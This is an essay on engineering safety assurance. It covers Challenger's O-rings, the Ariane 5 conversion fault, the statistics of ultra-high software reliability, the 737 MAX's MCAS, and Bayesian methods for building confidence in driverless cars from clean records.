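Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, said the nozzle ring had lost 0.171 inches, well over the limit of 0.090, because the limit applied only if the first ring sealed, and this one never had. He blamed a leak check at too low a pressure, which had let the putty hide a bad ring, and said the field joints were already checked at a higher pressure. He may well have been right about that ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that the failure still cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints. I think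 she was right, because Mulloy had conceded that the limit held only if the ring sealed, and it was doubtful that a ring would seal in freezing weather.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Twenty-four successful flights could not show which estimate was right, because even at 1 in 100 a run of 24 had a 79% chance of occurring. Feynman argued that a system with a failure rate that high usually produces near-failures first, and the eroded O-rings were near-failures. Counting the flights with erosion simply as successes left out the most useful evidence in the record.

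He found standards slipping in the certification of the main engines too. Under the original rule, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the certified time, and the FAA counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. For one set of blades, NASA eventually set a limit of 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had first found cracks. By then the argument was that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke.

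### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this kind of drift the normalization of deviance. The University of Chicago Press' *The Normalization of Deviance* quotes her as saying that engineers and managers redefined each instance of damage "as an acceptable risk". Her *System Effects* explains why this seemed reasonable to them. The shuttle was experimental, and something unexpected happened on every mission. After a ring was damaged, the next flight often had little or no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some incidents looked too unusual to recur. Later the damage became so frequent that people took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

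Vaughan doesn't think recklessness explains this. NASA stopped flights for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. But schedules and budgets left little time or money to fully study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate, and senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information. The same pattern preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. For years, pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles without destroying one.

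She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but the Presidential Commission quotes the head of the astronaut office calling it "the secret seal". Knowledge of the problem was probably less widespread than she suggests, although a briefing at headquarters in August 1985 covered the erosion in enough detail that the commission thought it should have led to action before the next flight. Her explanation still holds, because the people at Thiokol and Marshall who knew most about the damage were the ones who kept approving flights.

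### Ariane 5's inherited software

Feynman thought much better of the shuttle's flight software. An independent group tested it as a sceptical customer would. He warned against cutting those tests, because a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. The Ariane 5 team seems to have tried to avoid that danger by not changing software that already worked.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out a rocket's orientation and motion. Ariane 5 carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the standby unit shut down about 37 seconds after main engine ignition, and the active one shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as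 flight data. The computer then swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

Both units had stopped at the same instruction, which converted a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer. The number, called the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and on Ariane 5 it exceeded 32,767, the largest value such an integer can hold. The conversion belonged to a routine that aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that staff could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature.

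Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They examined every operation that could stop the program and found seven variables that might cause a failed conversion. They added protection for four. They left three unprotected, partly because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%, and reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. If $B(t)$ is the horizontal bias at time $t$, the decision was sound only if

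$$B(t)\le 32{,}767$$

for as long as the routine ran. On Ariane 4's trajectory this held. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and it did not.

The team therefore had a clean record and an analysis, but neither supported using the software on Ariane 5. The flights had all followed Ariane 4's trajectory, and the margin existed only on that trajectory. The board found no evidence that anyone had used any trajectory data when analysing the unprotected variables. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

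The standby unit gave no protection, for the same reason that NATS's backup gave none in 2023. If two units each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a random hardware fault, and the faults are independent, both will fail about once in a million flights. But when both run the same program on the same motion data, a design error that stops one will also stop the other. The units were designed to shut down after any software error, so both did, although their hardware was working. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced that design decision to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults.

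### Tests that could have exposed the faults

Closer study of past flights would have helped NASA much more than it would have helped the Ariane team. Rubber erodes gradually, so the shuttle's joints showed damage years before one failed completely. An integer conversion works perfectly up to its limit and fails just beyond it, so another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would have given no hint of the problem. The highest horizontal bias on those flights would have been more useful to know than the number of successes, provided someone compared it with the limit and allowed for Ariane 5's faster trajectory.

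For Challenger, much of the necessary evidence already existed. In 1985 Thiokol compressed O-rings and then pulled the metal away at roughly the rate at which the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered when the test ended after ten minutes. According to an engineer's account in the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, managers at first thought the results too sensitive to release, though Thiokol reported them to Marshall that August. The commission concluded that a careful analysis of the flight history would also have revealed the link between cold and O-ring damage, but neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one.

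One successful cold firing of the whole joint could have been falsely reassuring if the joint was looser than the one that failed. After the accident, engineers built small rigs that reproduced the opening of the gap. With an initial gap of 0.020 inches, the rings usually sealed even at 25°F. With a gap of 0.004 inches, the estimated average in the joint that failed, they did not seal at 25°F and sealed consistently only at 55°F. The smaller gap squeezed the ring so tightly that it filled its groove, and gas could not get behind it to push it into place.

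Finding the Ariane fault required a simpler test. The supplier could have put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated accelerometer signals for the Ariane 5 flight, which the board said would have exposed the failure. The supplier did not run this test, mainly because the specification omitted the trajectory. The full-system simulations could also have caught the fault, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models in place of the real units, partly because the units should already have been qualified on their own. The project thus relied on the unit test for conditions that test had never covered. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the trajectory data from the flight, and it failed in the same way.

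## Flight-control software and the one-in-a-billion requirement

One simulated flight with the right trajectory would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5's software. An airliner's flight-control software, which turns pilots' commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces, is harder to check because nobody can list every situation that will arise in decades of service. Aviation authorities limit the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition in such a system to about $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion, per flight hour. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

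The figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British officials in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed roughly a tenth of them on aircraft systems. They assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk:

$$10^{-6}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

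This requirement is more reasonable than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure. That implies about 100 million flight hours, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft. If all hundred conditions occurred at exactly the maximum allowed rate, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average. But somebody still has to show that a program meets the requirement.

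### What a clean test can show

Littlewood and Strigini assumed that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$ per hour. (A program doesn't wear out. It fails on certain inputs in certain states, and the randomness lies in when one of them turns up.) The chance of $t$ hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. They described an observer's initial opinion about $\lambda$ with a gamma distribution,

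$$p(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda},$$

in which $a$ and $b$ act roughly like a number of failures and a number of hours that the observer has already seen. After $t_0$ hours of testing without a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies this by $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, which simply replaces $b$ with $b+t_0$. Averaging $e^{-\lambda t}$ over the revised opinion gives the chance of a further $t$ clean hours:

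$$P(T>t\mid t_0\text{ clean hours})=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}.$$

For an observer with no prior knowledge, they treated every failure rate as equally likely, which corresponds to $a=1$ and $b=0$. The formula becomes

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t},$$

a close relative of Laplace's rule of succession. It equals one half when $t=t_0$, so a clean test gives even odds that the program will last as long again. Anyone who wants a median time to failure of $10^9$ hours must first see $10^9$ hours of clean running, or about 114,000 years. A clean test of 1,000 hours, about six weeks, leaves a chance of roughly one in 1,000 that the program will fail in the next hour. That is a million times too high.

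Most engineers know something about a program they have built, and Littlewood and Strigini conceded that the flat prior is unrealistic. They took a more modest goal, a median of one million hours, and asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to accept it after 1,000 hours without a failure. The last two rows below are prior opinions they tried, and the first row is a more sceptical one for comparison.

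| $a$ | $b$ (hours) | Chance of a million clean hours, before the test | The same chance, after 1,000 clean hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.11 | 837 | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 332,333 | 49.9% | 50.0% |

The sceptic remains sceptical, and the other two observers reach 50% confidence but started close to that level. With any test that a developer could feasibly run, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior.

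Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion without using a prior in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure would not be enough for a good estimate.

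Butler and Finelli also asked whether debugging could shorten the wait. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extends the curve to predict later rates. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years because rarer bugs take longer to appear. Removing a rarer bug also reduces the failure rate less.

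### Why software has no proof load

A bridge engineer can avoid this kind of waiting by applying one heavy load, but Littlewood and Strigini explained why a software engineer usually can't. Software usually has no stress variable like weight to increase, and it tends to fail on particular combinations of events instead. Its response to inputs is also discontinuous, so success on one input doesn't guarantee success on a very similar one. An engineer can make a beam three times as strong as it needs to be, but it is unclear what the equivalent safety margin would be for a program. Heavy processor load is a kind of stress, and testing under it does find bugs, but nobody understood its effects well enough to turn the results into a failure rate.

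Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failing or gradually deteriorating, then fails on 29 February 2020.

Many faults are far rarer than that. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. That is about 44 million hours, so if one such fault had a catastrophic effect, its failure rate would be more than twenty times the $10^{-9}$ limit. A tester running a single copy would almost certainly never see the fault, but the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would meet it about every thirteen years.

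Littlewood and Strigini also warned that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured under one set of conditions into a rate for another.

### Other grounds for confidence

If testing can't supply the confidence, perhaps the way engineers built the program can. A developer may have used the same method before and succeeded every time. With each project as one trial, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ projects at

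$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After ten successes, the eleventh program has an 11/12 chance of success, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it falls short. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and no measure of similarity exists. Littlewood and Strigini asked, for instance, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, which controls the aircraft electronically. The calculation also assumes that the first ten programs met the one-in-a-billion requirement, which nobody could know without a vast amount of use.

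Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether the redundant units fail independently. The backups at NATS and on Ariane 5 failed because they ran the same program as the primary units, so a developer might instead have separate teams write different versions and let the computer take a majority vote. Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each fail once in a million runs, with one run per second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together during a given hour is about $10^{-8}$. If they don't, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

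Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. Versions can fail together because programmers sometimes make the same mistake and because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in four million, but they fail together on one in 4,000.

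Diversity still helps. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's analysis of the same experiment, in which he found that voting among three versions improved reliability by a factor of between five and nine. That is far less than the improvement they would give if they failed independently. A developer also can't easily measure how much the failures overlap. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, versions fail together a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a hundred-year test would probably show no joint failure.

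Proof avoids the sampling problem. Littlewood and Strigini thought it might eventually provide practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem. They worried mainly about the gap between the model and the real system. A bridge designer can allow for that gap by adding extra strength, but a programmer can't. Automated proof has since become much more practical, as Daniels and Tudor point out, but the gap between model and system remains.

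The remaining option is to change a trusted design a little at a time and keep each version in service long enough to build up its own record. This can fail even for machines, since reinforcing one part may shift the strain to a weaker one. In software, a fix can introduce a new fault of any severity. Littlewood and Strigini cited evidence that the reliability of some large programs eventually levels off, because each further fix is as likely to do harm as good. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the parts separate and their interactions simple.

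A single Bayesian calculation can combine all of this evidence. A successful development method improves the prior, and a test without failures then improves the estimate. Littlewood and Strigini found that the combination supports a somewhat stronger claim than either would alone, but nothing close to $10^{-9}$.

### What regulators did instead

The industry standard for airborne software, DO-178, prescribes a development process, and aviation regulators chose not to ask for a software failure rate. In a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, DO-178 explains that the available methods for estimating software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". The current edition warns developers not to infer a failure rate from having followed the process.

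The FAA reasons that exhaustive testing suits simple systems but is impossible or impractical for complex ones. A manufacturer can instead use development assurance, which means defining the requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The more severe the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however improbable, be catastrophic. Littlewood and Strigini criticized certifying software by its development process. In their reading, the authorities demanded a very low failure probability, found that nobody could demonstrate it, and accepted an insufficient method instead.

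British nuclear regulators' guidance from 1991 did not let anyone claim a probability of failure below $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, keeps this limit for any single computer-based safety system, though the regulator would consider a lower figure if software engineering improved enough. A developer can test a claim of this size. About 46,000 representative tests without a failure support it with 99% confidence, because a system that failed once in 10,000 demands would have only about a 1% chance of passing them all.

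A plant that needs more protection has to get it from a second system. The Sizewell B reactor required a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ per demand, typically reached by multiplying $10^{-3}$ for the primary protection system by $10^{-4}$ for the secondary. Multiplying them assumes that the two systems fail independently, which was defensible because the secondary system was simple hardware. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation still regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently, so it normally expects a simple hardware backup.

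This arrangement would be hard to copy in aircraft. A reactor protection system waits for a demand, and a tester can reset it to the same state before each trial. ONR accepts statistical testing only for systems of this kind. Flight-control software runs continuously, and its behavior can depend on what happened several minutes earlier. A reactor can also shut down when its protection system is in doubt, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying until it can land.

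### The argument twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their own argument and found its basic message still valid. Faster and cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But as the number of simulated hours grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks each answer is correct. Some requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, needed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per demand, a hundred times lower than at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini were also disappointed that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

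They objected to readers who thought they had set a universal limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ on the reliability that developers can show for software. That limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for, and a few lines of code in a reactor differ greatly from an air traffic control network.

Their main change would be to put more emphasis on confidence, and in particular on the probability that a program is perfect. Good development practice is much stronger evidence that a program has no faults than that a faulty program fails at some particular tiny rate. Someone who is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults can be at least 90% sure that it will survive any length of service, but under the earlier formula the chance of survival shrinks towards zero as the period grows. The remaining 10% chance that the program has dangerous faults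 still needs a separate argument. A clean record can contribute to that argument, an idea that has since been developed in conservative Bayesian inference.

### Certified software and the 737 MAX

Daniels and Tudor think the situation is better than Littlewood and Strigini feared. They object to software failure rates altogether, because most programs keep some memory of earlier runs and their surroundings change, so the chance of success varies from run to run. They prefer to judge the certification process by its results. In nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to DO-178B software (the 1992 edition) failing to implement its requirements correctly.

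This record is substantial. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets in service, and if each flies nine hours a day, a fleet that size flies a billion hours in about eleven years. But the record combines many different programs, and some of the aircraft may carry software older than the standard, so it is better evidence for the process in general than for any one new program. It is also consistent with the 1993 argument, according to which a very long period of use could eventually reveal extreme reliability. A new program has no such history when it first carries passengers, so they still have to rely on something else.

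The record also excludes software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX less than three months old crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another, less than four months old, crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 (Daniels, 2020, *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents*). Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the US regulator approved it again after 20 months (Hampton and Daniels, 2021, *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*).

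Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. It relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wing meets the air. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The FAA's review (2022) listed safety issues including the single sensor, the repeated commands and how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. In *Correctness by Construction*, a discussion among safety engineers, Daniels (2020) saw no evidence that the software had violated its requirements. MCAS's engineers seemed to have considered only a single activation.

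Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as "major". On the FAA's current scale, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a failure in the next most severe category, "hazardous", may occur only about once in ten million. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) argues that a hazardous rating would have forced Boeing to use a fail-safe, two-channel design. Boeing's hazard assessments assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the accident crews had not responded as assumed. The NTSB also faulted the FAA guidance behind such assumptions for not adequately accounting for how several simultaneous alerts might affect a pilot's response.

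The design had also changed. MSDN Magazine reported that MCAS could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at a time, while Boeing's documents to the FAA gave 0.6. Another participant in *Correctness by Construction* cited a congressional finding that Boeing had changed the conditions for activating MCAS without revisiting the risk. Earlier 737s had flown for decades without this function, so their service had not tested it, even though the MAX looked like a stepwise improvement on them. Boeing had assessed a single activation with a crew that recognised it. The accident crews faced repeated activations along with several other alerts, and only the assumption about pilots connected the assessment to that situation.

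Daniels and Tudor agree that the MAX was a failure of requirements, which they call the weak link in avionics software. They add older cases, including an Airbus A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw in 1993 partly because a requirement delayed its spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered weight. They recommend formal methods to make requirements complete and consistent. Formal methods could have helped with MCAS if someone had specified that one faulty sensor must never drive the stabilizer fully nose-down. A proof that MCAS met the requirements Boeing wrote would probably have succeeded.

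## Staged release of driverless cars: how far a clean record can be extended

A driverless car has a less strict numerical safety target than flight-control software. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed one person for about every 92 million miles driven. At 25 miles per hour, that is one death in 3.7 million hours, a rate a few hundred times higher than aviation's target of one in a billion. But the car's main functions depend on machine learning, and the methods engineers use to verify conventional software work poorly on learned systems, so much of the evidence has to come from driving.

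### The 275-million-mile test

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how much driving that would take. If $R$ is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the chance of $n$ such miles is $R^n$. To reach confidence $C$, a tester chooses $n$ so that a car only just as safe as the benchmark would pass with probability $1-C$:

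$$n=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

The same formula gives the 46,000 clean tests for a reactor's protection software. With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence,

$$n\approx\frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Even this is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. A car as safe as the average driver would fail the test 95% of the time, and one twice as safe would fail it 78% of the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Testing for more common events takes much less driving. A car could be shown to match the human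 rate of reported injuries after 3.9 million miles without one, and the rate of reported crashes after 1.6 million miles without a crash.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before the cars were released, that they were safe enough. They recommended pilot studies, and regulation designed from the start to change as evidence came in. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Thomas (2016) added that the test cars must encounter the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with, a requirement the arithmetic does not include.

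### Using only the beliefs one can defend

RAND's 95% confidence means that a car worse than the benchmark would probably have failed the test, not that the car has a 95% probability of being safe. To get that probability, an engineer needs a prior, and the previous section showed how strongly the prior can determine the answer when failures are rare. She may be able to defend one statement about the car, such as "I am 90% sure that it meets our design goal", but hardly a whole probability curve.

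Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only part of her prior belief. It considers every prior consistent with what she has said and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to RAND's problem. In its hypothetical example, a developer is 90% sure that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and wants to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as they are.

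Let $\theta$ be the developer's prior confidence, $\varepsilon$ the design goal of $1.09\times10^{-10}$ deaths per mile, and $p$ the human rate of $1.09\times10^{-8}$. After a clean record, the worst prior puts all of the 90% exactly at $\varepsilon$, because an even safer car would be likelier to produce that record. It puts the other 10% just above $p$, where an unacceptable car is hardest to expose. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence is

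$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this to 0.95 gives

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 19-\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p-\varepsilon}.$$

For $\theta=0.9$ the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. For $\theta=0.1$ it is 476 million.

The developer's prior confidence reduces the amount of driving needed. If she is already 90% sure, her odds are 9 to 1, and the driving only has to roughly double them to reach the required 19 to 1, or 95%. If she started at 95%, she would not need any driving at all. However many clean miles the car drives, the method never supports a claim stricter than $\varepsilon$, because she gave no reason to believe in anything better.

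Once a record includes deaths, the conservative method requires far more miles than the classical one. Zhao and colleagues asked how many miles a record with 43 deaths would have to cover to show, with 95% confidence, a death rate 20% below the rate for human drivers. The classical method requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative method, with the same 90% prior, requires 79 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% could come partly from a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without using machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. They would also look at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. But a safety monitor's effectiveness depends on which mistakes the rest of the car makes, so an engineer can't measure it on one car and assume the same figure for another.

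These calculations assume that nothing changes, which is never quite true. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion from December 2025, a researcher who worked on the method defended using them anyway. He argued that a claim is overoptimistic if the evidence doesn't support it even when all of that evidence is assumed to be relevant. He still saw developers claim great safety on far too little evidence.

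### A shorter promise

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which a developer can't justify releasing driverless cars without showing that they are safe, but can't show that they are safe without releasing them. Developers usually get around this by releasing a few cars, watching them, and then releasing more. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence each stage justifies.

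They replaced the claim about a lifetime failure rate with a smaller one, that the fleet will have no mishap caused by its self-driving functions over a stated amount of future driving. The engineer supplies one number, $P$, her prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it has one, let $x$ be the chance that the fault would have stayed hidden during the driving so far. If future driving will be $r$ times past driving, the chance that it stays hidden throughout both is $x^{1+r}$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of no mishap in the future:

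$$\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{1+r}}{P+(1-P)\,x}.$$

Since $x$ is unknown, the method uses the value between 0 and 1 that minimizes this expression. For $P=0.9$ and $r=5$, the minimum is about 0.94, at $x\approx0.69$. A fault with this $x$ had a 69% chance of staying hidden so far but has only a 16% chance of staying hidden through five times as much further driving. The expression is larger for a much worse fault, which would probably have appeared already, and for a much milder one, which would probably stay hidden.

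The same formula gives these minimum probabilities of a future without a mishap:

| Future driving as a multiple of past driving | Prior confidence 90% | Prior confidence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| 1 | 97.4% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 94.0% | 65.2% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 51.6% |

After a clean record, even someone who initially gave even odds of a fault can be fairly confident that the cars will drive another tenth of the distance already covered without failing. For much longer distances, the probability of no failure falls back towards the initial probability that the cars have no fault, as Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993.

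The confidence horizon is Bishop and colleagues' term for the amount of future driving for which a clean record gives the required confidence. If the fleet stays constant, the horizon can be expressed as time. For example, if it is five times the past driving, two clean months give the required confidence for the next ten.

A growing fleet uses up the same mileage sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total mileage grows with the square of time. After a period $t$, the horizon $h$ then satisfies $(t+h)^2=(1+r)\,t^2$, so

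$$h=\left(\sqrt{1+r}-1\right)t,$$

or about $1.45\,t$ when $r=5$. One clean year covers about the next 17 months, where a constant fleet would have had five years. If the developer doubles production after five years, the horizon drops at once from 7.2 years to 5.8.

Faster growth is worse. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the total mileage of Waymo, the largest US operator, doubled from 100 million in July 2025 to 200 million in February 2026. A fleet that kept doubling its total every seven months would drive five times its past mileage in about 18 months. That horizon would never get longer, however many clean years went by. (Waymo's cars have had crashes, so the method doesn't apply to its record as it stands.)

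Suppose a developer running a small trial is 80% sure that the accident rate is no worse than one per 100 million kilometres. This is slightly weaker than a claim of no fault, but the difference adds a risk of only 1% over the first million kilometres, so Bishop and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. If she wants 90% confidence that each stage will pass without an accident, the horizon is three times the driving done so far. She could run one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. The fleet would then have driven 13 car-months, which supports another 39, or a little over four months with nine cars.

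The argument fails after one mishap, because the mishap shows that the system has a fault, and the engineer said nothing about how bad a faulty system might be. Abandoning the argument is reasonable early on, since a car that should crash less than once in 100 million kilometres but crashes in its first 100,000 is probably less safe than its developer thought. It becomes unreasonable later, because even an acceptable car will eventually crash if driven far enough. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for the early release of ordinary cars, and perhaps for the whole life of vehicles with simple tasks in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in a mine.

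### Rare conditions and new ones

The calculation allows for rare conditions that the fleet hasn't yet met. Suppose the cars always crash on a certain kind of flooded road, which the fleet meets on average once in ten million miles. The fleet has a 61% chance of not meeting such a road in its first five million miles, but only an 8% chance of not meeting one in the next 25 million. This is close to the worst fault the formula allows for, so the 94% already reflects this risk.

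It stops doing so if the floods become more common. In the extreme case, the past driving contained no such roads and the future driving contains many. The fault was then certain to stay hidden in the past and is almost certain to appear in the future, and the formula reduces to

$$\frac{P+(1-P)\cdot 0}{P+(1-P)\cdot 1}=P.$$

The clean record has added no evidence about how the car will handle flooded roads. Any confidence the engineer still has comes from her prior, which she has to be able to defend for those roads in particular.

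Bishop and colleagues require that past and future trips have the same distribution of every characteristic that affects safety, including visibility and temperature. A summer of driving is a poor sample for predicting safety in winter, and a single test car can't cover all the regions where a large fleet will operate.

The car must also stay the same, but developers of ordinary driverless cars often update the software. Bishop and colleagues would accept the old record if the developer could show convincingly that an update made the car no less safe. A falling rate of disengagements, when control passes to a human driver, doesn't show this. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and some dangerous moments pass without one because nobody notices them. As the car improves, its supervisor may also trust it more and watch it less. Zhao and colleagues add that even when the downward trend is real, the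 latest update may have made the car worse in ways that haven't yet appeared in the data.

### Moving a record to another setting

Moving to a new city doesn't have to mean starting from zero. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the engineer can defend a second number, $\varphi$, her confidence that the car is no more dangerous in city B than in city A. After 69 million miles in A without a death, the further driving needed in B depends heavily on it:

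| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Death-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles. At 80%, the requirement is more than twice what city A needed from scratch. This is because the engineer had a strong belief about the car's safety in A, but for B she has only the comparison.

Driving more miles in A helps only up to a point. The worst prior includes a car that is almost perfect in A and unacceptable in B, and such a car would produce a very long clean record in A. Past a certain length, a clean record therefore increases the suspicion that A is unusually easy, and B then needs more testing.

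Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked through a gentler change, the same car in the same city moving from winter to summer. They objected to the usual practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. If the car fails in a fraction $x_A$ of winter scenarios and $x_B$ of summer ones, the chance of getting through $n_A$ and $n_B$ of them without a failure is

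$$(1-x_A)^{n_A}(1-x_B)^{n_B}.$$

The winter record affects the conclusion about summer only through the engineer's belief that $x_B\le x_A$, rather than being discounted by a fixed amount. The method again uses the worst prior that fits her beliefs.

In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor is 80% sure, for each season, that a driverless car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. She wants to claim that it fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. She is 90% sure that the car does no worse in summer than in winter, and can support this by pointing out that adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. They report that with 200 clean summer scenarios, her confidence in the claim is 0.844 without any winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios, after which the gain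 levels off. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

These confidences look too high for a true worst case. One prior that fits all the stated beliefs puts 80% on a summer failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 and 20% just above one in 1,000. After 200 clean summer scenarios it gives

$$\frac{0.8\times0.9999^{200}}{0.8\times0.9999^{200}+0.2\times0.999^{200}}\approx0.827,$$

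which is below 0.844. Another admissible prior gives about 0.85 with the winter evidence included. On those figures the winter record adds at most two percentage points, not five and a half. The old evidence still counts for something, but for less than the published example suggests.

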